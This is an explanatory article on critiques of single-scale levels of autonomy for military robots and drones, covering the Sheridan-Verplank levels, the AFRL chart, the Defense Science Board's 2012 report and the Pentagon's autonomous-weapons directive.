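# Defense and human-robot interaction critiques of one-dimensional autonomy levels

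## What are levels of autonomy, and what does a single scale claim?

A level of autonomy is a step on a ranked list that runs from full human control of a machine to full control by the machine itself. Engineers assign levels to drones, ground robots, undersea vehicles and cars, either to the whole machine or to one function, such as steering. Military planners have used levels to set development targets and compare programs. The lists differ in length and wording, but in most of them, more of the work passes from the person to the computer at each higher level. In the early 2010s, several researchers in human-robot interaction and an advisory board to the US Secretary of Defense argued that ranking autonomy this way was a mistake.

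Every such list concerns an older engineering problem called function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. A drone mission, for example, involves planning the route, holding the aircraft on it, pointing the camera, interpreting the picture and deciding what to do next. The designer assigns each of these tasks to a person, a computer or some mixture of the two, and a list of levels gives the mixtures names. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the advisory report at the center of the later dispute, notes that designers have often made these choices implicitly, without examining how much manpower or maintenance they would require.

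### Ten levels for an underwater arm

The best-known list of autonomy levels came from research on undersea machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how a person could control a remote underwater vehicle, especially its mechanical arms and sensors, with help from a computer. The intended tasks were search, object recovery and manipulation.

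Divers were reaching their depth limits at the time, and no robot could do one-of-a-kind underwater jobs alone. The practical course was supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions, the computer carries them out alone for a short period under restricted conditions, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. In one system under development at MIT, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut by recording positions and setting force limits, then start the routine later with one button. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

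Work of this kind needs words for the many ways a person and a computer can split a decision. Sheridan and Verplank supplied ten, which in paraphrase run as follows:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
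5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and has to report afterward.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

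The sharpest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, only what the person finds out changes. The number therefore tracks several things in turn: who comes up with the options, whose consent counts, who gets told, and finally who starts the job. These often change together in practice, but they don't have to.

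The US Navy appears to have paid for the work behind the 1978 report. The report's catalog record lists a contract number with the Office of Naval Research's prefix, and a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on a related manipulator project names that office as the sponsor of Sheridan's MIT research on undersea supervisory control. The Defense Science Board instead attributes the levels to Sheridan's early work for NASA, citing his 1992 book rather than the 1978 report. The error doesn't affect the Board's argument, but the undersea setting matters because the list began as a way to describe how an operator and a computer share a task, and much of the later trouble came from using it to grade entire vehicles.

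### Four stages instead of one

Two decades later, Sheridan helped show the limits of the single list. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Their premise was that automation changes what people do rather than just reducing their work. They pointed out that the ten-step list deals mainly with deciding and acting. It barely covers computers that filter what a person sees before any decision comes up.

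They therefore divided a task into four stages and let each one have its own level:

- **Acquiring information:** pointing a sensor, or highlighting part of what it picks up.
- **Analyzing information:** combining readings, or predicting where a moving object will go.
- **Deciding:** choosing among possible actions.
- **Acting:** carrying out the choice.

One of their examples was a US missile-defense system, Theater High Altitude Area Defense. It had fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, since a person kept control of the execution. A single number for that system would not show that the person controls the firing but relies on software for nearly everything that would justify it.

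The model also did not specify how high each level should be. Parasuraman and colleagues told designers to consider first the effects on the human operator, such as workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. A designer who follows this procedure can deliberately choose a low level.

By 2000, the leading academic model already ranked each stage separately from low to high, so a whole system had four values. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, a project on controlling several drones at once, instead split the job by task, with separate levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. An objection that applies only to giving each machine a single number does not apply to either design.

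### A scale becomes a development target

In 2000 the Office of the Secretary of Defense needed a measure of autonomy for an initiative on fixed-wing drones, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) defined ten Autonomous Control Levels as a standard for measuring progress. The Office's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002) gives their labels. Level 1 is a remotely guided aircraft. At levels 2 to 4 the aircraft diagnoses its own faults, adapts to failures and flight conditions, and replans its route on board. Levels 5 to 10 concern groups of aircraft: coordination, tactical replanning, tactical goals, distributed control, strategic goals and, at level 10, fully autonomous swarms.

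Three years later, the directors of the military services' research laboratories had adopted the levels as their definition of autonomy in unmanned aircraft. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) plots the levels against the years from 1955 to 2025 and places individual aircraft on the chart. The chart also marks levels as goals for two combat aircraft programs then in development.

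People at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) openly described a shift of decisions from pilots to machines. Clough (2002), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, described a progression in which the human starts as the pilot, then becomes the operator and later the supervisor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* quotes an AFRL team, also writing in 2002, as saying that its metrics came from the insight that it was designing algorithms "to replace pilot decision functions."

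Both lists have ten steps, but they measure different things. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a relationship between a person and a computer, while the AFRL levels mostly describe what an aircraft or a group of aircraft can do. A swarm could be at the top of the AFRL list and still wait for a person's approval before every attack, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. The AFRL labels above level 4 all describe groups, so none of them fits an aircraft that flies alone, however well it copes with damage, weather and changed plans.

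The 2002 roadmap says that the services will probably need adjustable levels of autonomy, because rules of engagement differ between peacekeeping and open war. It also contains a second numbered list, for a drone control system then in development, in which higher numbers mean more human control rather than more autonomy. At level 1 the operator only receives relayed images, and at level 5 the operator controls the aircraft from takeoff to landing. The chart of Autonomous Control Levels is much simpler than the text around it, with one marker per aircraft and a trend that rises over the years.

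### Four claims in one number

Someone who uses a single scale of autonomy may be making any of four claims:

- **Ordering:** for any two cases, one is at least as autonomous as the other.
- **Discrete steps:** the levels are separate, with real breaks between them.
- **One value per machine:** a single level describes the whole machine.
- **Higher is better:** moving up the scale is an advance.

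These claims are separate, though people tend to accept or reject them together. For example, a drone might fly itself and report what it has done, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Its software might also pick out objects for the camera to examine, but point the camera at each one only after an operator approves, which is level 5.

The claim that a machine has one value fails here, because the drone's flying is at level 7 and its camera is at level 5. Averaging them gives 6, which on the list means that the operator gets a chance to veto an action before it happens, and neither function works that way. Averaging is also invalid on an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the steps but not the distances between them. The other three claims still hold. Each function has a clear level, the levels are distinct, and a planner could want both to go up.

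A single scale can fail to rank two versions of a drone even if the drone only points its camera. Suppose one version needs approval before pointing at each target but reports what it found only on request, while another needs no approval and always reports. The second acts more freely, but the first leaves the operator knowing less about the results. Sheridan and Verplank's list has no proper place for the first version, because reporting becomes optional only at levels where the computer no longer asks for consent.

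Comparing whole drones raises the same difficulty in a more general form. A single scale is what mathematicians call a total order, in which every pair of cases has a ranking. The example drone is (7, 5), with flight first and camera second, so it ranks above a drone at (5, 5). A drone at (1, 7) is steered by hand, while its camera chooses and examines targets freely. Neither it nor the example drone is higher on both values, so they have no ranking until somebody decides how much weight to give flight and camera. Two values per machine therefore give only a partial order. Four stages with ten steps each would give 10,000 possible profiles, and most pairs of them would have no ranking without a rule for weighting the stages.

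Whether autonomy comes in discrete steps is a separate question. The operator's approval might cover one truck, every truck on a certain road, or any vehicle in a valley for the next hour. These permissions involve only the camera, and they can be ordered because each hands over more than the one before. But a permission can widen by one more road or one more minute, so any line a designer draws between "approves each target" and "gives standing permission" is a convention. Not every step is arbitrary, though, since there is a real break between a camera that stops when the operator is silent and one that proceeds.

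Finally, if the designer removes the approval step, the camera goes from level 5 to level 7. It clearly ranks higher, but whether the drone is now better depends on things the scale leaves out. If the software often mistakes tractors for military trucks, the change wastes camera time that the operator would have saved. But if the software is accurate and the operator has six drones to look after, waiting for approval was probably the bottleneck.

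The lists do not all rely on the same claims. Sheridan and Verplank's list assumes that levels are ordered and discrete, at least for a single task. Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model drops the claim that each machine has one value, and it leaves the designer to choose the best level case by case. The AFRL chart, read as a guide to development, depends on all four claims. An argument that refutes the chart might therefore not refute the four-stage model, so it matters which claim a critic is attacking.

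The main events in the dispute fall between 1978 and 2014:

- **1978:** Sheridan and Verplank publish their ten levels.
- **2000:** Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens apply levels separately to four stages of a task.
- **2003:** Work begins on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps levels but adds the difficulty of the mission and the environment. NIST lists AFRL among the participants and Clough among the contributors. The framework models appear in NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007).
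- **2011:** Matthew Johnson and colleagues introduce coactive design, a method that starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on one another.
- **2012:** The Defense Science Board recommends that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy.
- **2013:** Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods publish *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which counts the idea that autonomy has a single dimension among the myths.
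- **2014:** Johnson and colleagues publish a full account of coactive design as a working method.

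## Why did the Defense Science Board tell the Pentagon to abandon levels?

In March 2010 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics asked the Defense Science Board how the US military could get more out of autonomous machines. The Board, a federal advisory committee, gives the Secretary of Defense independent, nonbinding advice. It set up a task force led by Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organization. The ten other members came from universities, the defense industry, the retired officer corps and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

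The Under Secretary wanted a roadmap for exploiting autonomy on the battlefield as quickly as possible, and an account of what was holding it back. Over the next year and a half, the task force made site visits and heard 24 briefings, mostly from the armed services, military research offices and six defense manufacturers. It also reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy, which it did not name.

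### The Board wanted more autonomy

The task force concluded that the services were using too little autonomy. Software could already land an aircraft, plan its path or bring it home after a lost radio link, but the services used it inconsistently. Small drones that soldiers flew in the field often needed two people, one to fly and one to watch the video. The task force thought that existing software could let one person look after several of these drones part-time. The software would plan a flight path from the soldier's description of what to look for, then flag likely finds in the video.

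Early commentators treated the Board's call for greater autonomy as the main news. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) puts it in the title, and Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, relayed a similar account by the reporter Spencer Ackerman. Neither mentions the recommendation to abandon levels. The Board thought levels were one of the things slowing autonomy down, although its recommendation, read alone, could be mistaken for a warning against autonomous weapons.

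In their slides on the task force's findings, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, Murphy and Shields (2012) described the main benefit of autonomy as extending what people can do, rather than simply taking over their jobs. They added that coordinating people with machines might require more staff or investment.

### The case against levels

The Board's basic complaint was that levels make designers focus on the computer alone when they should consider the computer and its operators together. A program manager who has to deliver a drone at a certain level by a certain year would naturally list the functions the software needs at that level and build them one by one. But the best way to accomplish the mission, such as spotting a roadside bomb before a convoy reaches it, is some mix of human and machine work. A list of software functions leaves out the displays, alerts and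 handovers that make the mix work.

The Board gave an example of what this way of thinking can hide. Some developers hoped that one operator could supervise many drones, as an air traffic controller supervises many planes. When a plane has trouble, the pilot on board deals with it, but a drone operator must suddenly start flying an aircraft that may be damaged and whose state may be unknown. A DARPA program had shown one operator controlling four aircraft when everything went as planned, but it had not explored what would happen after a serious failure.

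The Board also held that delegation to a computer varies continuously and that a machine performs many functions at once, each with its own division of labor between human and computer. In its view, levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in separate grades and that a type of vehicle can operate at one grade for a whole mission.

The Board read Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer are sharing work at a given moment. It didn't blame Sheridan, but thought military planners had mistaken the levels for a series of development stages, each harder to build than the one before. A higher level isn't necessarily harder to build. Moving a camera from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list means that it acts if the operator stays silent, a change that might take a programmer an afternoon. Making the camera's choices reliable enough for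 that could take years, and it would be just as hard if the operator still had to approve every choice.

This criticism applies less well to the Pentagon's own chart. The AFRL levels measured technical progress from the start, so planners who treated them as a roadmap were using them as intended. The complaint about too much attention to the machine is a stronger criticism of that chart.

The Board also claimed that roadmaps of this kind produce brittle machines, which work well in expected conditions and fail abruptly outside them. It reasoned that developers who work through a list of functions neglect the less visible ones, such as showing the crew whether the software is still pursuing the mission's priorities. When conditions change, people have to fill the gaps, so the service adds staff. The machine is also hard to reassign to a new mission, and crews who can't see what it is doing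 don't trust it.

Finally, the Board thought that levels encourage fears of "unbounded autonomy", meaning machines that act beyond anyone's control. It warned that commanders who picture autonomy as a sealed box start to think in terms of "us versus the computer". This objection matters only to someone who wants commanders to use more autonomy, as the Board did. It is also hard to check, because the Board offered no survey of commanders and blamed academic debates about robot ethics for some of the same distrust.

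### One mission, several levels at once

The Board's best argument is that several functions run at the same time, as a single mission can show. In this invented example, an armed drone circles above a road at night while its crew watches a truck. The example draws on the Board's descriptions of drone operations around 2011, with some plausible details added. The last column gives the nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

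| Function | Who controls it at this moment | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the circuit | The autopilot follows preset points and reports its position to the pilot | 7 |
| Keeping the camera on the truck | Software tracks the truck after the sensor operator approves it as a target | 5 |
| Checking the aircraft for faults | Software runs the checks and alerts the crew if it finds something important | 9 |
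| Planning a route around bad weather | Software selects a new route, which the pilot may or may not use | 4 |
| Interpreting the video | Analysts on the ground watch it | 1 |
| Deciding whether to fire | A commander decides, and the crew launches the missile | 1 |

These six functions are at five different levels. Labeling the drone by its most independent function makes it level 9, even though it cannot interpret its own video or decide to fire. Labeling it by its least independent function makes it level 1, which wrongly implies that the pilot steers it by hand.

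Now suppose the radio link fails. The sensor operator can't approve a new target, the analysts lose their picture, and nobody can order the drone to fire. The aircraft flies itself home, and the pilot can't overrule it until the link returns near the base. The pilot then lands by hand. Within an hour, control of the flying has passed from a supervised autopilot to an unsupervised one and then to a person. A full description would need an entry for each function in each situation. Six functions in four situations (takeoff, circling, lost link and landing) already make 24 entries.

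A single level can also lead planners to work on the wrong problem, because a program could move up the AFRL chart while the number of people supporting each aircraft grew. Automating more of the flying does not help the analysts, and it may give them more hours of video to watch. According to the Board, the growth in data from Predator drones required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Each round-the-clock patrol needed 19 analysts, and the Board expected new wide-area cameras to raise that number to as many as 2,000.

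These points count against assigning one level to a whole machine, but not against assigning levels to single functions, as every row of the table does. The Board itself concluded that a system can "be in more than one discrete level simultaneously", which makes sense only if the levels mean something. Changes over time are more awkward for a designer who assigns levels function by function, because the assignments need revising for each phase of the mission, but this makes the description longer without making it wrong.

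### A continuum is still a single line

Instead of using discrete levels, the Board described autonomy as "a continuum from complete human control of all decisions" to broad delegation under high-level supervision. A continuum is still ordered, so the Board kept the idea that autonomy has one dimension.

In the next sentence, the Board discussed concurrent functions, which make it impossible to give a whole system one position on the continuum. The two statements are consistent if each function has its own continuum, but the Board described "system autonomy" as what varies. Its case against discrete, system-wide levels is much clearer than any case it made against a single dimension.

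The Board's wording is inconsistent elsewhere too. In its chapter on acquisition, the Board discusses how testing must change "as the level of autonomy increases". In an earlier chapter, it sorts space systems by degrees of autonomy, from limited to full. An appendix repeats that passage but replaces the degrees with the specific functions that designers allocate to the spacecraft, so an editor apparently corrected one copy and missed the other. These slips don't refute the Board's argument, but they do suggest that "level of autonomy" is useful shorthand even for people who want to get rid of it.

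### Did levels cause the staffing problem?

The Board found that a single round-the-clock drone patrol could easily require 170 people, and that the Air Force had declared the staffing of its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem. But the Board didn't show that autonomy levels contributed much to this staffing problem.

The Board itself gave several other causes. The services had rushed prototypes to Iraq and Afghanistan, where troops used them for jobs nobody had planned. Demand had grown from an expected 20 patrols to 85. The Board also wrote that developers had originally designed these systems as remotely operated demonstrators, with little thought about which decisions a computer could take over. This weakens the argument most, because a roadmap based on levels can hardly have distorted the autonomy of aircraft designed with so little attention to autonomy.

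An example from Afghanistan has the same weakness. A task force member had studied teams that cleared roads of bombs there in 2009. Insurgents hid bombs in drainage pipes under the roads and blocked the entrances with lumps of cement, which often kept robots out. This is a simple example of brittleness. The soldiers wanted to modify their robots, but they weren't authorized to and might have had to pay for any damage. Procurement rules explain their difficulty better than levels do.

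The Board also linked more autonomous platforms to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot air-defense missile system among other work. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted this passage in its summary. The deaths are a good reason to worry about brittle automation in general, but the Board didn't trace the failures of Patriot, or of any other named system, to a choice designers made to reach a particular level of autonomy.

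A proper test would compare programs that used levels as milestones with similar programs that didn't, measuring the staff each machine needed, its failures and the cost of giving it a new mission. The Board made no such comparison. It relied on briefings, selected cases and the judgment of experienced people, which is normal for an advisory study. Its claim about brittleness may well be right, but it has much weaker support than the concurrency argument, which requires only an accurate description of one mission.

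### Is any system fully autonomous?

The Board told commanders that no fully autonomous systems exist, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is fully autonomous. Goldsmith included this line in the account he passed on. The Board reasoned that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree and that designers set limits on what the software can do. For the second point, it drew on social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, according to which a program's actions depend on the information it has, the time it has to compute and the quality of its algorithms.

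Whether the claim is true depends on how little supervision is enough. The Board described "taskable agents", machines that take sole responsibility for a mission while their operators do something else. It also described a Navy project to let large undersea vehicles operate in coastal waters for more than 70 days without human interaction. One can call such a vehicle supervised because somebody still chooses its mission, sets its limits and reads the results. But if it counts as supervised even when nobody can step in on day 40, the claim rules out very little. The point about designers' limits is weaker still, because every program has such limits, including one that does great damage.

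The claim is also not an argument against levels, because a scale can have an end point that nothing reaches, as the temperature scale does at absolute zero. It is more useful as advice, since a commander who accepts it will ask who is supervising a machine and how quickly that person could intervene.

### Who wrote the argument, and what they had read

David Woods of Ohio State University sat on the task force and, a year later, co-authored the "myths" paper, which argues against the idea that autonomy has a single dimension. He wrote or edited about twenty of the works in the Board's bibliography. The bibliography also includes two 2011 papers on coactive design by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues. The Board's report and the "myths" paper are therefore not independent verdicts against levels, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

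The bibliography includes little work from the other side. It omits ALFUS, the NIST-led framework, and the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, and nobody from NIST appears among the briefers. The task force may have come across ALFUS in studies it didn't name, but it never discussed the framework. The omission matters because the Board insisted that an autonomous capability has no value apart from its mission, environment and users, and ALFUS had already added mission and environment to its levels.

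The Board cited a 1997 paper by David Kaber and Mica Endsley on operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing and then struggle to take over. The Board left out the paper's proposed remedy, which, as the title indicates, was to use intermediate levels of automation to improve safety.

### Three versions of one recommendation

The Board worded its recommendation in three ways: it told the Pentagon to abandon "the debate over definitions" of levels, "the use" of levels, and "efforts to define" them. Murphy and Shields used the last version in their slides. The Board's covering letter of July 2012 doesn't mention levels.

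The choice of words matters in practice. The task force had seen the services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money on competing definitions. An office that kept the AFRL chart and stopped arguing about its wording would save that money and comply with the first version but violate the second. The Board probably meant the second, because the heading above it calls for a new framework to replace levels.

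The Board's arguments are reasons not to assign one level to a whole vehicle or treat levels as milestones, but they don't justify abandoning levels altogether. A designer could still use a level to note that, during a landing, the computer proposes a heading and the pilot approves it. By the Board's own account, Sheridan created his levels to describe arrangements of that kind.

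## What did the Board propose instead, and did the Pentagon follow?

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with an "autonomous systems reference framework", in which a design team examines a system from three views to work out who makes each decision, how that changes during a mission, and what side effects autonomy has on the rest of the organization. The Board called its version a candidate and expected the Pentagon to refine it.

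There is little sign that the Pentagon followed the Board's proposal. Officials repeated the framework in a 2015 briefing and organized research around the Board's priorities, but autonomy levels stayed in use. In 2025, the Pentagon's guidebook for testers listed three of them.

### Who decides, and when

The cognitive echelon view covers decisions at each layer of command. The Board distinguished three kinds of user:

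- **The vehicle or sensor operator** handles movement, sensors, communications and status checks.
- **The team leader** plans and replans the mission and coordinates several vehicles.
- **The mission commander** assesses the wider situation, decides what to do about it and deals with contingencies.

At each layer, a person, a computer or both together can do the work. The Board found that designers had put most of the autonomy at the bottom, where software turns waypoints into flight paths and keeps sensors on their targets. Higher up, staff still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although optimization software suits that job well. An autonomy level assigned to the aircraft can't show this gap, because the missing software belongs in a headquarters.

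The Board also expected coordination to matter more as individual machines became more autonomous. For example, if two drones can each replan their routes, the team leader needs to know both new routes in time to prevent the drones from leaving the same stretch of road unwatched.

In the second view, the Board divided a typical mission into initiation, implementation and termination, and expected people and computers to swap roles as events unfolded. Designers had concentrated on the routine middle part, such as following a planned route. The Board saw further uses for autonomy in preparing contingency plans, noticing that a plan had gone out of date, and sorting the collected data on the way home.

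The table below applies both views to the armed drone watching a truck. The entries are invented, though most follow the Board's examples.

| | Initiation | Implementation | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Software handles the takeoff while the operator monitors it | Software follows the route and tracks the truck once the operator approves it as a target | Software lands the aircraft |
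| **Team leader** | Software proposes routes and backup plans, and the leader chooses | Software watches for failures, and the leader decides whether to replan | Software sorts the video, and the leader checks what it flags |
| **Mission commander** | The commander sets limits on what the aircraft may do alone | The commander decides whether to fire or send another drone | The commander decides what the next mission needs |

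This describes the drone more usefully than any single number. For example, readers can quickly see that the commander in this design gets no help from software at any stage.

### Five ways autonomy can backfire

The third view concerns side effects. The Board compared autonomy to a balloon. Autonomy can expand what a system can do, but neglecting any of five trade-offs can pop the balloon.

| Trade-off | What autonomy can add | What can go wrong |
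|---|---|---|
| Optimality and resilience | More precise results in situations the designers understood | The system becomes more brittle |
| Efficiency and thoroughness | Better use of computing power | The system sticks to a wrong plan or struggles to revise it |
| Centralized and distributed action | Actions that suit each layer of command | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Local and global views | A better balance between close detail and wide coverage | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
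| Short-term and long-term goals | More trust, because the handling of risk fits the mission's priorities | Collaboration and coordination break down |

The Defense Science Board labeled the third trade-off "impact" and the fourth "perspectives" in its table, longer discussion and slides, but its list of short definitions swaps the two.

In its summary, the Board promised a detailed example from the use of Predator drones. But it mentions the Predator under only two of the five trade-offs it discusses, and some of the examples fit better than others.

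**Optimality and resilience.** An algorithm can find the best route only in conditions its designers modeled, and it may do badly in others. New capability also tempts commanders to operate close to its limits, leaving nothing in reserve for surprises. The Board's example was the surge in demand for drone patrols, which better illustrates the second danger. The services were short of people because they wanted far more patrols than they had planned for, and a less optimized algorithm would not have helped.

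**Efficiency and thoroughness.** Software saves computing time by assuming that the situation is the expected one. For example, a drone might plan a route around a storm using the morning forecast. If the storm moves, the drone may not detect the change because it has stopped checking whether the forecast still holds. Or it may detect the change but revise the route too hastily, without leaving enough fuel to get home. The Board wanted software that understands the intent behind a plan and devotes more computing power to the plan when events start to diverge from it. The Board gave no example from the field.

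**Centralized and distributed action.** A drone on a stealth mission may need to decide more for itself, presumably because radio traffic could reveal it, but somebody has to keep its actions consistent with everyone else's. According to the Board, commanders who distrust machines that act on their own leave them unused, and those who trust them too much get surprised. Too much centralization leads to micromanagement.

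**Local and global views.** A close view of one place can hide or distract from what is happening around it. The Board's example was the extra analysts needed for the Predator's data. This is the best of its examples because the aircraft did its own job well but created more work for people elsewhere.

**Short-term and long-term goals.** The Board estimated that the Predator's operating costs could fall by 30% if the aircraft, rather than a person, handled takeoff and landing. That saving is a good reason to automate them, but it doesn't show a conflict between short-term and long-term goals. The Board's warning signs illustrate such a conflict better. They include avoidable deaths from friendly fire, failures that investigators blame on human error, and units that pass the risk or blame for a machine to one another.

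Designers can consider all of these trade-offs and still use levels. Parasuraman and colleagues had already asked designers to weigh side effects before choosing a level. The Board added a concern for people far from the controls, such as the analysts who receive the video.

### Can the framework do the work that levels did?

Levels were popular partly because they are easy to use. An official can use them to compare two aircraft, set a target in a contract and check whether the supplier has met it. A replacement has to support these tasks, or its proponents have to show that the tasks are unnecessary.

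**Comparing systems.** Suppose one drone lands itself and another plans its own routes. A team could fill in the same table for both and see exactly where they differ, but couldn't use the framework to determine which is more autonomous. The Board would probably have replied that a buyer should ask which drone does the mission with fewer people and fewer failures. That answer helps a buyer, but not an official who needs a rule for deciding which of several hundred weapons need special approval.

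The framework is clearly better than a chart of levels for setting a requirement. A supplier could meet a target like "Level 6 by 2015" without making anyone's work easier. A team that had thought about echelons and phases might instead write, "When the radio link fails, the aircraft selects its own route home, and it reports the route to the team leader when the link returns."

But the framework offers little help with wording such a requirement. The Board wrote that people and computers can share a function but did not distinguish the ways of sharing it. Sheridan and Verplank's list has separate steps for an aircraft that waits for approval, one that allows time for a veto and one that reports afterward, and these differences matter a great deal. The Board presented the framework and levels as rivals, but a designer could sensibly use the framework to identify what to specify and levels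 to help word it.

The framework's weakest point is that it doesn't define a test. The Board wanted requirements and design reviews to address the five trade-offs explicitly. It said designers would need a formal measure of brittleness to balance optimality against resilience, but it didn't provide one. Without that measure, a reviewer can ask whether a drone is brittle but has no standard for failing it. Many of the Board's warning signs, such as surprising breakdowns and higher training costs than promised, also appear only after a service has bought the system. The Board knew that testers lacked good methods for autonomous systems, and it separately recommended developing such methods.

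### What the Pentagon took up

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for the defense industry, contains the clearest trace of the framework in later Pentagon work. Jon Bornstein led the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinated autonomy research across the armed services and defense agencies. The president's budget for 2015 put that research at $149 million.

An early slide lists the three views and adapts one of the Board's favorite lines: neither the warfighter nor the machine is truly autonomous. It leaves out the advice to abandon levels. After that slide, the framework plays no visible part in how Bornstein organized the research, which falls into four areas:

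- perception, reasoning and intelligence in machines
- interaction and collaboration between people and machines
- teams of many machines
- testing and evaluation

These areas closely match four research priorities that the Board listed in 2012. The Pentagon seems to have followed the Board's advice on what to study but only quoted its advice on how to design. The briefing is limited evidence because it can't show what program managers discussed in design reviews. But if the Pentagon had been using the framework regularly, it would probably have shaped more than one slide.

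The same briefing still used the language of levels, which the Board wanted to retire. One research goal matched the Board's point about shifting roles: people and machines together should be able to "adjust the level of authority and decision-making" to suit the mission and their relative performance.

Bornstein also described a study of whether the military could license autonomous systems for particular tasks, somewhat as it qualifies human operators. Such a license would avoid grading the whole machine and would give officials a yes-or-no answer, which the three views don't provide. The Pentagon had no plans at the time to study the idea further.

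The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) focused on institutional strategies for using autonomy more widely, building demand for it among the forces, and speeding up the technology's development. Neither levels nor the 2012 framework was among these three areas. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the study's recommendations also covered adversaries' use of autonomy and weaknesses in computer networks. The Board saw military value in faster decisions and in keeping people out of danger, and it acknowledged potential risks.

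The Air Force developed its own approach in *Autonomous Horizons*, published in two volumes in 2015 and 2019. Mica Endsley, who had co-written the 1997 paper on intermediate levels that the Board cited, was the service's chief scientist when the first volume appeared. That volume called for "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task can pass back and forth between an airman and a machine as circumstances change. This agrees with the Board's view of missions, but designers can still use levels by describing a handover as a move from one level to another.

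### Official policy draws a line at one decision

The Pentagon's binding policy on autonomous weapons took a different approach from the Board's. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, four months after the Board's report. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January, was still the latest version of the directive in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

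The directive classifies a weapon by the part that a person plays in choosing its targets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats its definitions, which in paraphrase are:

- **Semi-autonomous:** after activation, the weapon is meant to attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous:** after activation, the weapon can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator.
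- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** this is an autonomous weapon that an operator can override while it works.

These categories form a short scale of human control, from semi-autonomous weapons to unsupervised autonomous weapons, but the scale covers only one function. How well the aircraft flies, plans routes or diagnoses its own faults doesn't affect its category. The drone watching the truck is semi-autonomous at most, because a commander decides whether to fire, even though its software could run the rest of the flight.

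The categories also affect which weapons need approval from three senior officials, first before formal development begins and again before the services field them. A policy official needs to know whether a weapon falls under this rule, and the Board's framework, a table of functions and phases, would leave that open to argument.

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense defended drawing the line at a decision instead of a technical measurement. It cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A numerical threshold encourages developers to aim for it or stay just below it, and technology soon overtakes it. The Department noted that the 2012 directive needed only minor changes by 2023, despite a decade of rapid progress in AI. The same reasoning counts against the AFRL chart, which turned a measure of autonomy into a development goal.

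On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

The memorandum is official policy, but most of the specific proposals for change have come from outside the government. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would include software that is missed when each vehicle is classified separately. If a program sifts the intelligence and picks out the target, the person who approves the strike may have little basis for disagreeing, even if the missile is simple. The proposal is closer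 to the Board's echelon view than the directive is, because it covers more than the vehicle.

A commentary in Just Security made the more modest proposal of tightening definitions. It argued that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, along with the newer idea of "agentic warfare", and that this confusion could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

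The Board had dismissed the debate over definitions as a waste of time and money. The two positions can be reconciled, because an engineer can decide who should approve a camera target without defining autonomy, but an official applying a rule about autonomous weapons has to know what counts as one.

Congress was also considering rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) reported a committee vote, which doesn't by itself make the rules law.

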